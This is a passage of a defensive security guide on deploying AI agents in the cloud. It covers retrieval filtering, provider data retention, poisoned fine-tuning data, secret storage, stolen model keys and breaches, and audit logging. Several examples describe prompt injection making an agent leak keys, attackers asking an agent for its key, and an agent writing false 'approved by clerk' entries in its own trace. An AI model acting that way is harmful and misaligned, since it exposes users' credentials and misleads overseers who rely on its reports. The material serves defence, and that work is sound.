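Suppose the retailer indexes 200,000 order records from 50,000 shoppers, an average of four each. With filtering, every record has a customer number, and each search covers only the records of the shopper who is asking. As with the order tool, the customer number used in the search must come from the shopper's signed token.

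The filter also has to apply before the search. If the system first finds the ten closest records among all 200,000 and then removes other people's, it will usually have nothing left. Order records are similar, so the average number of the shopper's own records among the ten would be only 10 × 4 / 200,000 = 0.0002. A developer who notices the empty answers might remove the filter and tell the model to ignore other customers' orders, which would put strangers' addresses into the prompt.

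Separate indexes are safer because the cloud's permission system can enforce the separation. If the support agent's role can't open the staff index, a missing filter in the code won't expose staff documents. But one index per shopper would mean 50,000 indexes to update and delete. The retailer could instead keep one index for each audience, such as shoppers, warehouse staff and managers, and filter by user within it where necessary.

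Order records probably don't belong in an index. The order tool can find an order by its exact number and check the token each time, so a search by meaning adds little. The tool also reads the live database, whereas an index can keep a deleted file or an employee's old permissions until the next update.

### What the providers do with prompts

All three providers promise not to train foundation models on customers' prompts without permission. They differ more in what they store to detect abuse. The table draws on AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Microsoft's data terms, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and abuse monitoring rules. The Microsoft column covers Azure Direct Models, which Microsoft hosts itself, including OpenAI's models.

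| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry, Azure Direct Models | Google's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on prompts | Not for base models | Only with permission | Only with permission |
| Access by the model's maker | None | None | Customers must share data with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| Storage for abuse monitoring | Varies by model: none for Claude Opus 4.8, flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, all traffic for Claude Fable; up to 30 days | A sample of suspicious traffic, for human review | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days; all traffic for up to 30 days with "Advanced AI" models |
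| Where processing can take place | Other regions if the customer enables cross-region inference | Other geographies with a "Global" or "DataZone" deployment | Any region through the global endpoint |

AWS copies model makers' software into accounts that only the Bedrock team runs, to keep the makers out of them. Customers can't inspect such arrangements and have to rely on contracts and audits, but they can check their own settings.

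On Bedrock, the retailer can set retention to "none", and AWS then blocks any model that requires storage. The setting covers only one region, so an agent in a new region starts with each model's default retention. A project's setting also overrides the account's, so a developer who can edit a project could permit human review there even if the account forbids all retention. AWS shows how an organisation-wide policy can prevent this.

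Microsoft doesn't state in its data terms how long it keeps the sample for human review. A Microsoft employee told a customer that it was up to 30 days (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). Customers can apply to turn off this storage and, once approved, can confirm in the Azure portal that content logging is off.

Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from the 90-day prompt logs. But zero retention on its platform also requires turning off caches that can last 24 hours and avoiding some features. Google logs queries for up to three days when an agent bases its answers on Google Search, and logs prompts and outputs for 30 days when an agent uses Google Maps. Customers can't turn off this logging for either feature.

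### Why the strongest Claude models come with retention

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, whose prompts and outputs must be kept for at least 30 days on every cloud. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that serious misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, so checking each request and then discarding it isn't enough. That is a reasonable argument for monitoring, but the model's maker doesn't have to hold the data. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme will let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. In the meantime, eligible customers have zero retention, but on Bedrock that exception ends on 31 December 2026.

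The terms on Bedrock have already changed once. In June 2026, InfoQ (2026) quoted AWS's warning that customers who opted in to retention for Fable 5 would see their data leave AWS's security boundary. AWS now states that the data stays inside that boundary and that AWS staff do any human review.

Data handling on Google's platform is less clear. Google requires customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic analyses the data there, but a customer with sensitive data should get a written answer on whether it leaves Google's cloud.

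Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the contract for these models, allows Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account and have people review them where necessary. One employee with the right permission can accept the addendum for a whole project, and the platform's standard administrator role includes that permission. The retailer should not give developers this permission. It could also choose another model for the support agent, since looking up parcels doesn't require the most capable one.

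Claude on Foundry has different terms from Microsoft's own models because Anthropic runs the service and processes the data. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, some models can run on Azure's infrastructure, where Anthropic also stores any retained prompts. The Fable models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. A retailer that approved Foundry after reading the terms for OpenAI's models would need to do another review before switching to Claude.

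### Where the processing happens

Calling a model through a European endpoint doesn't guarantee that the prompt will be processed in Europe. With a Global deployment on Foundry, Microsoft may process a prompt in any geography that hosts the model, but it keeps stored data in the geography the customer chose. A DataZone deployment in an EU country keeps processing within the EU. On Bedrock, by contrast, if a request from Frankfurt goes to another region and the model requires retention, AWS stores the prompt in the region that processed it.

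Claude on Foundry has no EU data zone, so European customers can choose only between global processing and processing in the United States. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow the use of Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason. InfoQ adds that Anthropic is subject to the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data that American companies hold abroad. AWS, Microsoft and Google are also American companies, so switching between them doesn't avoid that law.

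The retailer's baseline should therefore name the permitted deployment types as well as the permitted regions. A reviewer can check both before launch.

### Knowing where data came from

Data can also be harmful because of what it contains. On 22 May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on protecting the data that organisations use to train and operate AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) describes the goal of the guidance as secure, trustworthy data that resists tampering. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) lists the risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses the guidance mainly to government, defence and critical infrastructure,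 but the same risks apply to a retailer.

The usual protection for the supply chain is provenance, a record of where each item came from and who has changed it. If a supplier reports a break-in, the retailer can then find and remove all of that supplier's product sheets from the index.

An integrity check detects changes made to a file after it was approved. A program calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, at approval and again before use. If even one character has changed, the two hashes won't match. Microsoft recommends such checks for models, along with a review of where the training data came from. The approved hashes should be stored where the people who edit the files can't change them. A matching hash doesn't prove that the file was safe to begin with. A product sheet that arrived with a hidden instruction will pass every check if nobody noticed the instruction before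 approving the file.

Poisoned data is data that an attacker has planted to change how a model behaves. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 old support chats, and an attacker has planted 200 that describe refunds for lost parcels being given without any checks. Those are 2% of the total, but if only 250 of the chats concern lost parcels, the attacker wrote 80% of the chats on that subject. So a reviewer should sample by subject. Microsoft also wants different people to develop, review and deploy a model, so that one person can't put a poisoned version into use.

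Data drift happens when live data gradually becomes less like the training data, for example when the retailer starts selling furniture and shoppers ask new questions. Drift can make an attack harder to notice if staff come to expect odd answers.

### Where to keep secrets

Some outside services still require a password or a permanent key. Developers often put these secrets where the agent can easily find them, which also makes them easy to steal:

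- In a prompt, the model can repeat the secret to a shopper, and the provider may store it with the rest of the text.
- In an agent's image, anyone who may download the image can read it, as Zenity Labs did with other agents' code. Older versions of the image still contain the secret after a developer removes it from the newest one.
- In an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts, any code in the same process can read it. It may also appear in error reports, or fall into the hands of someone who breaks into the company that hosts the software.

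All three clouds sell vaults, which are encrypted stores that release a secret only to identities on an access list and can record each retrieval. Staff can replace a secret in the vault without rebuilding the agent. The access list needs the same care as any other permission, since AgentCore's old default role could retrieve stored secrets throughout a region.

Having no secret at all is better where the service allows it. Microsoft recommends managed identities, which let a program prove its identity without a stored password. For Claude on Foundry, an agent can use a token from Microsoft's identity service instead of a permanent key. The token typically expires after an hour.

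The parcel company in the retailer's case accepts only a permanent key. Storing that key in a vault wouldn't be enough if the support agent could fetch it, because a prompt injection might make the agent reveal it. Instead, the small tracking service should fetch the key and add it to the request, so the key never enters the agent's code, memory or prompt.

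## What limits the damage when a model access key is stolen?

A thief with the parcel company's key can read delivery addresses. A key to an AI model is also attractive because the thief can use expensive computing that the owner pays for. Sysdig, a security vendor that began reporting on the practice in 2024, uses the term LLMjacking for the unauthorized use of someone else's cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials or exposed addresses.

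Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, showing that some victims ran up more than $100,000 in a single day and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves. Companies call Mandiant when an incident is serious, so smaller thefts are probably more common than these figures suggest.

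### Why thieves want access to models

*The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (Sysdig, 2024) describes some attackers who wanted free use of a model and others who sold access to people banned by a provider or to buyers in sanctioned countries. Resale has since become an organised trade. A reseller runs a gateway that forwards its customers' prompts using stolen keys. Because the victims pay the provider, the reseller can profit at almost any price. According to Google's investigators, some groups now only break in, then pass the access to others who sell it.

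Buyers may also want the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Providers such as Google forbid this in their terms and try to block it, but requests made with a stolen key appear to come from an ordinary business customer. Railway, a hosting company that attackers broke into in October 2026, believes the attackers wanted keys to sell for distillation, and two other platforms have also blamed it. But the calls went to the model providers, so the platforms could not easily see what anyone did with the answers, and the evidence for distillation is weaker than the evidence for resale.

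### Long-lived keys, short-lived keys and roles

A program can prove that it may call a model with any of three kinds of credential. The table describes them on AWS.

| | Long-lived key | Short-lived Bedrock key | Temporary credentials of a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | A developer, usually once | A person or program with a cloud identity, as needed | The cloud, when a program takes on the role |
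| What it permits | Whatever its own user account allows; for Bedrock keys made in the web console, calling any model and changing filters | What its creator may do on Bedrock | What the role's policies allow |
| When it expires | Often never | After twelve hours at most | After minutes or hours |
| How to stop it early | Deactivate or delete the key | Remove the creator's permission to use such keys | Deny the role's existing sessions |

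AWS advises against using long-term Bedrock keys in production, according to Sonrai Security's *5 AWS AI Controls Every Security Team Should Have*. When a developer creates one in the console, AWS creates a new user account for it, so the key isn't tied to the developer's identity and may keep working after the developer leaves. A company can ban these keys across all its accounts with two rules, one that blocks their creation and one that blocks their use. Neither rule covers ordinary AWS access keys, which can also call models and often give access to other services, so those keys need a separate rule.

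Azure and Google Cloud also let customers use tokens instead of keys. Azure issues two permanent keys for each model resource so that staff can replace one while the application uses the other. Either key gives access to every model on that resource. A customer can disable the keys and accept only tokens from Microsoft's identity service. Google's API keys don't expire by default either, but the owner can restrict the addresses and services they work with. A program on Google Cloud can instead use its service account's tokens, which normally last an hour.

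The retailer's twelve agents don't need model keys, because each agent's execution role can call the model. Companies usually create keys when someone outside the cloud account needs access. Suppose the marketing team hires an outside supplier to write product descriptions, and the supplier's service calls Bedrock at the retailer's expense. The easy solution is to create a long-lived key and paste it into the supplier's settings page, but the key's safety then depends on the supplier's security.

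### The October 2026 breaches

In October 2026, attackers broke into a series of platforms that hold model access keys for their customers. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine companies that disclosed incidents that month, and soon added three more. Both work for Wiz, a cloud security vendor owned by Google. They found no single flaw behind the attacks, but the public reports all describe attackers searching environment variables, where developers often store keys.

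| Platform | Cause according to the company | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Stolen internal credentials, then a break-in at the outside company that hosted its development machines | Protection of internal credentials; separation of development machines from customer data |
| Railway | A flaw in the isolation between customers' builds, and an internal system that trusted the build credential too widely | Isolation; least privilege |
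| Lightning | Access to credentials | Protection of credentials; the stated cause is too brief to say more |
| Zeabur | Weak credential management, permissions and isolation in an August breach; access to credentials in October | The same three in August; protection of credentials in October |

The Fireworks entry follows the company's November bulletin, as summarised in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). The causes given for Lightning and for Zeabur's October breach come from Read and McCarthy's summary of the companies' statements. Zeabur is closing down. Read and McCarthy blame the breach, but *Zeabur宣布將停止營運 消保官：退費原則應以原支付貨幣返還* (孫, 2026) reports that the founder also cited running costs and slowing growth.

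Railway has published the most detailed account, *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). The attacker used an unknown flaw to read a credential from a server that built several customers' software. Railway meant the credential only for finishing builds, but its internal task scheduler also accepted it, which let the attacker read the variables of other customers' builds. A scheduler that refused the credential would have closed that route. However, the attacker had also copied Railway's source code, which helped them find further routes after Railway replaced the credential. The attacker decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, about 100,000. The thieves then ran up $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges, according to eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026).

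The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, blamed an old system and warned that the breach may have exposed the AI keys of 1.4% of its users. Northflank, a hosting company, told customers to assume that the attackers had decrypted every variable. Some customers had already noticed strangers using their AI keys. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) adds that Northflank hadn't explained how the attackers got in.

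Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp, which also disclosed a breach that month, reported signs of an "agent swarm", meaning many AI agents attacking at once. Railway describes "a contest of agent speed". These claims are plausible, but they are the companies' own, and a company that has just lost its customers' keys has a reason to describe its attacker as formidable. In a separate case, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who used a coding chatbot and written playbooks to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours. It makes little difference to the owner of a stolen key whether the attacker uses agents or ordinary scripts, since either can test the key within minutes.

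The keys that customers give a supplier can also give access to more than models. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, David (2026) describes how attackers used a key that Cursor, a maker of coding software, had issued to Fireworks. The key gave access to records from Cursor's coding agents, and those records contained other credentials that someone used to tamper with a software extension Cursor distributes. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's licence data there without setting off Uber's alerts. David, a security engineer, recommends limiting each supplier's key to a narrow task and to known network addresses, and sending the supplier as little data as possible.

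### How one stolen key made 800,000 calls

Read and McCarthy followed two business customers' keys from one of these breaches. Both had previously seen heavy use from the supplier's own servers. They describe what happened to one of them, which they call Case A, in detail:

| Time | What the thief did | What would have stopped or revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the theft | Sent one test call from a home internet address, as part of a one-minute sweep of several organisations' keys | A limit to the supplier's addresses |
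| The next days | Made 14 to 120 small calls a day to check that the key still worked | Expiry; an alert on new addresses |
| Four days after the test | Called one model after another, from many makers, through dozens of addresses | A limit to approved models; an alert on new models |
| A few hours later | Looked up the account's quotas and, 22 seconds afterwards, began bulk use | A daily limit on calls |
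| The next half hour | Checked quotas and available models in many regions from a second machine | A limit to approved regions |
| The next 30 hours or so | Made about 800,000 calls, until someone dealt with the key | A spending cap; a faster response |

The thief averaged almost 27,000 calls an hour, and about 90% succeeded. Three-quarters of the successful calls went to Anthropic's Opus models. Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model, failed in both the first test and the later survey, although every other model in the survey worked. Fable may have failed because the customer had never accepted the data retention that Fable models require on Bedrock. If so, a setting that people choose for privacy also blocked the thief's access to the most expensive model.

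Quotas did little to limit the damage. On AWS, a quota limits how fast an account can use a model, and the platform throttles (refuses) calls above that rate. The key's policy allowed global routing, which sends each request to whichever region has capacity. The thief used global routing for every call, and AWS throttled only about 6% of them. Quotas also apply to the whole account, so a thief who reaches the limit can block the owner's programs from using the model.

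### Limits on address, region and model

Restricting the key to the supplier's IP addresses would have been the most effective single condition in Case A. The real calls came from the supplier's servers, while the thief's came from home connections and a hosting company, so AWS could have refused even the thief's first test. The restriction fails if the thief works from inside the supplier's systems, as at Fireworks, where the attackers ran their own workload on the company's development machines. Some suppliers also change their addresses often, so the retailer would have to update the rule each time or accept failed calls.

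The retailer can forbid global routing, which it may want to do anyway to keep prompts in Europe. Without global routing, each region's quota would have limited the thief in Case A. But a thief who can call every region separately can still divide requests among them, and the one in Case A surveyed many regions early on. The policy should therefore allow only the one or two regions that the supplier needs. Sonrai Security shows how a company can set such limits, and ban whole families of models, across all its accounts at once.

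Writing product descriptions doesn't require an Opus model. If the key in Case A had given access to only one small model, about 540,000 of the 720,000 successful calls would have failed. The thief could have sent the same prompts to the small model instead, but buyers pay less for access to a small model, and each call costs the victim less.

### Caps and alerts

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had no cap on its spending when attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026. A researcher had put the key on a personal cloud machine, where a fault switched off the login page. The attackers asked the agent on that machine for its key. They used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). METR did not have to pay because the provider had donated the credits. Its own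 experiments use so much computing that the extra use didn't stand out at first.

A separate key for the researcher's project, capped at $500 a day, would have limited the loss to about $10,500 over the three weeks. A single low cap for the whole organisation would have interrupted METR's research. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

An alert only sends a message, and it may arrive late because cloud billing data usually lag by hours. In Case A, a six-hour delay would have allowed another 144,000 successful calls. Counting calls as they happen is quicker. The retailer can do this with a model gateway, a program that receives all its model calls and refuses any above the daily limit.

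A gateway holds many keys in one place, which makes it a target. In October, an attacker published a credential-stealing version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many developers use as a gateway. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads in the roughly two hours before it disappeared. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which models the stolen AWS credentials could access. An attacker who compromises a gateway gets less from one that uses a role with temporary credentials than from one that keeps permanent keys in a file.

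Alerts on unusual behaviour can give much more warning than alerts on spending. In Case A, the thief's first call came from an address that had never used the key, four days before the bulk use. The thief's later survey of models gave another sign a few hours before the bulk use. An alert on volume would probably have missed both, since a hundred extra calls a day would be hard to notice amid heavy normal use.

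Whether an alert catches a thief also depends on what triggers it. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* describes a ready-made rule that triggers when someone uses a long-term access key to list the available models and then calls one within 15 minutes. In Case A, the thief's first test called a model without listing the models first, so this rule wouldn't have caught it. A simpler alert on any new address or model would have caught it.

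### How much expiry and a daily limit would have saved

The cost of a call depends on the model and the length of the text. If each successful call in Case A cost an illustrative ten cents, the bulk use would have cost 720,000 × $0.10 = $72,000.

If the key had expired twelve hours after the theft, the customer would have saved the whole $72,000, because the thief waited four days to use it. But if most keys expired quickly, thieves would use them sooner. If this thief had started immediately at full speed, the key would have worked for 12 of the 30 hours, enough for 720,000 × 12/30 = 288,000 successful calls.

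If the customer had capped successful calls at 20,000 a day, the thief could have made at most 60,000, because a 30-hour period can touch three calendar days.

| Condition | Successful calls | Cost | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, as in Case A | 720,000 | $72,000 | None |
| Twelve-hour expiry, thief waits four days | Almost none | About $0 | About $72,000 |
| Twelve-hour expiry, thief starts at once | 288,000 | $28,800 | $43,200 |
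| 20,000 calls a day | At most 60,000 | At most $6,000 | At least $66,000 |
| Both, thief starts at once | At most 40,000 | At most $4,000 | At least $68,000 |

The daily limit only slows the theft down, though it looks better than expiry if the thief starts at once. If nobody noticed, the thief could make 20,000 calls every day and reach the original 720,000 after 36 days. The limit also has to be high enough for the supplier's own calls. If the supplier needs 100,000 a day, a limit at that level would still let a thief make up to 300,000 in the same 30 hours, and the supplier's calls would fail once the thief had used up the allowance.

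As with an agent's temporary credentials, expiry doesn't stop an attacker who is still inside the supplier's systems and can obtain the next key. The retailer has to withdraw the supplier's access to shut that attacker out.

### Cutting off a key quickly

The October attack on LiteLLM began when an attacker used a key that the company had exposed by mistake in May. Staff had noticed and removed the file containing it, but they never revoked the key. Deleting the published file does not remove copies that other people have already made, so the retailer should revoke an exposed key before deleting the file.

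Replacing a stolen key can be harder than revoking it. On 21 October, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026) told all Railway users to change their keys and said that Railway had asked the AI providers to revoke them. The notice also said that Railway had paused all deployments, so customers couldn't roll out new versions. A customer whose program received its key only at deployment could cancel the old key but might have had no way to install a new one. A program that fetches its key from an outside vault while running avoids this problem, as long as its access to the vault is still safe.

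The retailer can rehearse cutting off a stolen key with the supplier of its product descriptions. One employee withdraws the supplier's access without warning the marketing team, and another records how long it takes for the supplier's calls to fail and what else stops working. If the refund agent also stops, someone has been sharing a key between it and the supplier.

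## What should be logged, and who should be able to change the logs?

Investigators could reconstruct the stolen key's 800,000 calls because logs held the time, address and model of each one. A wrong refund is harder to explain because it might result from a sentence in a prompt, a recently changed permission or a clerk's mistake. The retailer needs several kinds of record to identify the cause, and the platforms keep only some of them by default.

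| Record | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google's Agent Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration changes, such as a new role or filter | On | On | On, and customers can't turn it off |
| Model calls: which model, when | On for ordinary calls | Off | Off |
| Prompts and outputs | Off | Off | Off |
| Tool actions | Off for AgentCore's gateway | Off | Depends on the agent's own tracing |
| Network traffic | Off until the customer logs its own network | Same | Same |
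| Identity use: who signed in or made a call | On | Sign-ins on, callers of models off | Callers of models off |

CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, is on from the day a customer opens an account. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, it records who made an ordinary model call, when and from which IP address. Searches of a document collection and decisions by content filters are "data events", which customers have to enable and pay for. Customers can look up only recent events unless they create a trail, which saves events to a storage bucket.

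Bedrock records prompts only if a separate setting is turned on in each region. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that this setting covers only calls through the bedrock-runtime endpoint. Calls through another endpoint, bedrock-mantle, still appear in CloudTrail, but under a different source name, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. A developer who switches an agent to bedrock-mantle therefore stops its prompts from being logged without changing the logging setting.

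Customers must enable the gateway's records, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway*. Even then, the records have a gap that matters more for refunds. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* states that AWS redacts the contents of requests and responses, so the retailer would see that an agent called the refund tool, but not the order or the amount. The payment system has to record those details itself.

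Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* explains that Azure doesn't store logs of model use on Foundry until the customer creates a diagnostic setting. Tracing of prompts, outputs and tool calls starts when someone connects the project to Application Insights, Azure's monitoring service, and covers every agent in the project. A team that connects the project to measure response times will also start collecting shoppers' messages.

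Google Cloud's *Vertex AI audit logging information* states that configuration changes are always logged. For model calls, *Enable Data Access audit logs* compares one log that names the caller but holds no prompts with another that holds a sample of prompts but doesn't name the caller. If programs share an API key, the first log attributes all their calls to one service account. Calls made with a key from Google's "express mode" leave no audit log that the customer can see.

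### One refund, from the clerk to the database

Suppose a clerk asks the refund agent to refund €38 for a lost parcel, and the retailer has turned on every log it needs.

| Time | Event | Who writes the record | Identifiers in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | The clerk signs in and asks for the refund | Staff website | Clerk 17, session 804 |
| 10:02:06 | The agent starts work | Agent's trace | Session 804, refund agent, version 12 |
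| 10:02:07 | The model asks for the refund tool | Bedrock | Model request 5520, session 804, execution role |
| 10:02:09 | The agent calls the tool | Gateway | Tool call 91, clerk 17 |
| 10:02:10 | The payment system sends €38 | Payment system | Refund 3071, tool call 91, clerk 17 |
| 10:02:11 | The order's status changes | Order database | Refund 3071 |

Each record shares at least one identifier with another, so an investigator can start from the changed order and work back to the clerk. The retailer has to set up much of this linking itself. Bedrock fills in almost every field of a prompt log automatically, but the agent's code has to supply the session number. The agent's trace also has to list model request 5520 beside tool call 91. Hostile code in the runtime could falsify the session number and the trace entry, but it can't alter the identity that AWS records.

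If an identifier is missing, a particular question has no answer:

| Missing identifier | What the retailer can't establish |
|---|---|
| Clerk | Who asked for the refund, or whether anyone did |
| Session | Which conversation led to it, and so whether a hidden instruction was involved |
| Agent and version | Which instructions and tools the agent had at the time |
| Model request | Whether the model chose the refund or a malicious library called the tool directly |
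| Tool call | Whether the refund went through the gateway |
| Refund number in the database | Which payment explains the changed order |

Matching records by time is unreliable. Two clerks may refund the same amount in the same second, and AWS warns that entries in CloudTrail's files don't appear in order. A streamed answer, which the model sends piece by piece, also produces a second event when it ends, so counting events overstates the number of calls.

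*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows a click on "confirm" in the chat window, but the authorization server, which issues approvals, has no record of one. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim. For another email, the agent's log lacks the identifier that would link it to an approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it. The retailer should likewise rely on the payment system's record of an approval, because the refund agent could write "approved by clerk" in its own trace when no clerk was involved.

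OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, is working on common names for these fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes an agent's identifier and version, the conversation and the model's response, and makes prompt text optional. The names may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had not officially released them there by 21 August. The retailer can use the names now, but it should record which version it follows so that an update doesn't silently break its searches.

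### Why misuse looks like ordinary work

When an attacker manipulates the refund agent, the log shows the agent using its assigned role to call a tool it often calls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity produce audit logs that "appear legitimate". The attack is even harder to spot if detection software has learned to treat the agent's usual behaviour as safe.

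*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) supports the warning. It tested attacks that change the stored files of agents running on users' own machines. The researchers could identify the agent as the actor in all 21 attacks they checked, but also in all 21 matching harmless runs. Knowing which agent acted therefore doesn't reveal an attack, though it helps after someone has noticed the damage.

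Recording the delegating user, the person for whom the agent acts, makes it possible to check each action against that person's permissions. If the warehouse worker from the earlier example gets the agent to refund a friend's order, the refund looks normal in a log that records only the agent's role. If the log also records the worker's identity, a simple rule can flag the refund because the worker isn't allowed to request one. As with the order tool, the identity must come from a signed token, not from the conversation.

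This won't expose a hidden instruction that takes effect while an authorized clerk is using the agent. The clerk's name would appear in the log, even though the clerk did nothing wrong. The retailer then needs the conversation itself to find the cause and avoid blaming the clerk.

### Who can change the logs

The six agencies want agents to run in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and they want any request to delete logs held until a person approves it.

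The first rule is workable if it lets an agent send new log entries but not read, change or delete old ones. Taken literally, it would stop the agent from reporting anything. Zhang, Yang and Xu use this arrangement in a study of agent monitoring described below. An agent could still send false entries, so the retailer should get its main evidence from the gateway and the payment system.

The second rule should cover deletion and other ways of losing evidence, such as switching off a trail, shortening a retention period or disabling the key that encrypts the logs. Logs also can't help with an event they never recorded, as with the replaced program in Dialogflow CX.

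A separate log account protects records from an attacker who takes over the retailer's main account. The main account can deliver records there, but its administrators can't delete them. AWS suggests a separate account for gateway records, although the reason it gives is tidiness. AWS delivers Bedrock's prompt logs only to the account and region that made the calls, so the retailer has to copy them to the log account promptly, since an attacker could delete them in the meantime.

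Different people should administer the two accounts. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even then, outsiders have to trust the company that runs the log. This matters if the retailer has to prove something to a bank or a court.

Tamper-evident storage makes changes detectable. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes, a program calculates a hash for every entry from three things:

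hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

H is the function that produces the short fingerprint. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and a new hash for entry 40 wouldn't match the one that went into entry 41. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the retailer should regularly save the latest hash outside the log, for example in a bucket that blocks deletions until a set date.

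An intact chain can still be missing entries, because it protects only the ones that were written. Zhao therefore recommends testing completeness separately, against a record that the agent doesn't write. For the refund agent, the payment system's log can serve as that record.

### How much text to keep

If the support agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and calls the model three times in each, with 20 kilobytes of text per call, full logs take up 600 megabytes a day, or about 219 gigabytes a year. Much of this text is repeated, because each call resends the earlier conversation. Storing that much text is affordable, but searching it takes time, and the logs contain thousands of shoppers' names and addresses.

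The retailer could instead keep only metadata (times, identities, tools and linking identifiers) and a hash of each text, which would take perhaps one kilobyte per call. Or it could keep that metadata for every call and the full text of 5% of conversations.

| | Full content | Hashes with metadata | Metadata and a 5% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage per day | 600 MB | 30 MB | 60 MB |
| Can show what a hidden instruction said | Yes | No | For one conversation in 20 |
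| Can show which tools the agent called | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal data | Every shopper's messages | Mostly identifiers | Some shoppers' messages |

The retailer can use a hash to check that a copy of the text from somewhere else is genuine, but it can't turn the hash back into the text. A hash also protects short values poorly, because someone who has the hash of a six-digit order number can try all one million possibilities. The retailer should therefore use a keyed hash, which requires a secret to calculate.

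Random sampling is good for measuring quality but bad for investigating attacks. If the retailer keeps the text of a random 5% of conversations, an attacker who needs only one conversation has a 95% chance of leaving no text behind. If the attacker needs ten, the retailer still has only about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of having kept at least one.

Microsoft recommends recording full content during development and turning this off in production to protect sensitive data. That is reasonable for many agents, but it would leave the owner of a refund agent with no text to examine after a prompt injection. The retailer could keep the refund agent's full conversations for 90 days, because there are fewer of them and each can move money. It could keep all of the support agent's text for a few days, then delete everything except a sample and the conversations that triggered a filter or included a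 call the gateway refused.

Teams also have to keep logs long enough to investigate attacks they discover late. If an attacker plants a note in an agent's memory and nobody notices for six weeks, a 30-day log no longer contains the conversation in which the attacker planted it. Teams can keep the metadata for a year or more at little cost.

*aiAuthZ* reconciles deleting old text with keeping a log that nobody may change. The log stores each text encrypted and includes only its hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, a program erases the encrypted text and records the deletion, and the remaining entries still verify.

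Access to the logs should also be limited. On Foundry, Microsoft warns that project members with a general log-reading role can see the traces, and makes the customer responsible for telling users what it collects. The retailer can let developers read response times and errors, but require anyone who wants to open a shopper's conversation to record a reason first. Passwords and keys should never enter the logs, because anyone who can read the logs could use them.

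### How well logs reveal misuse

AWS's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, analyses CloudTrail records once a customer enables it. AWS gives the example of a user who signs in from a new place and removes Bedrock's content filters or changes the bucket that supplies training data. Azure counts the calls its content filters block and the users whose behaviour looks abusive, according to Microsoft. These services could reveal a stolen login or a user who repeatedly misuses the system. Neither provider publishes a detection rate with these descriptions. Neither service would be likely to flag a refund that stays within the agent's permissions.

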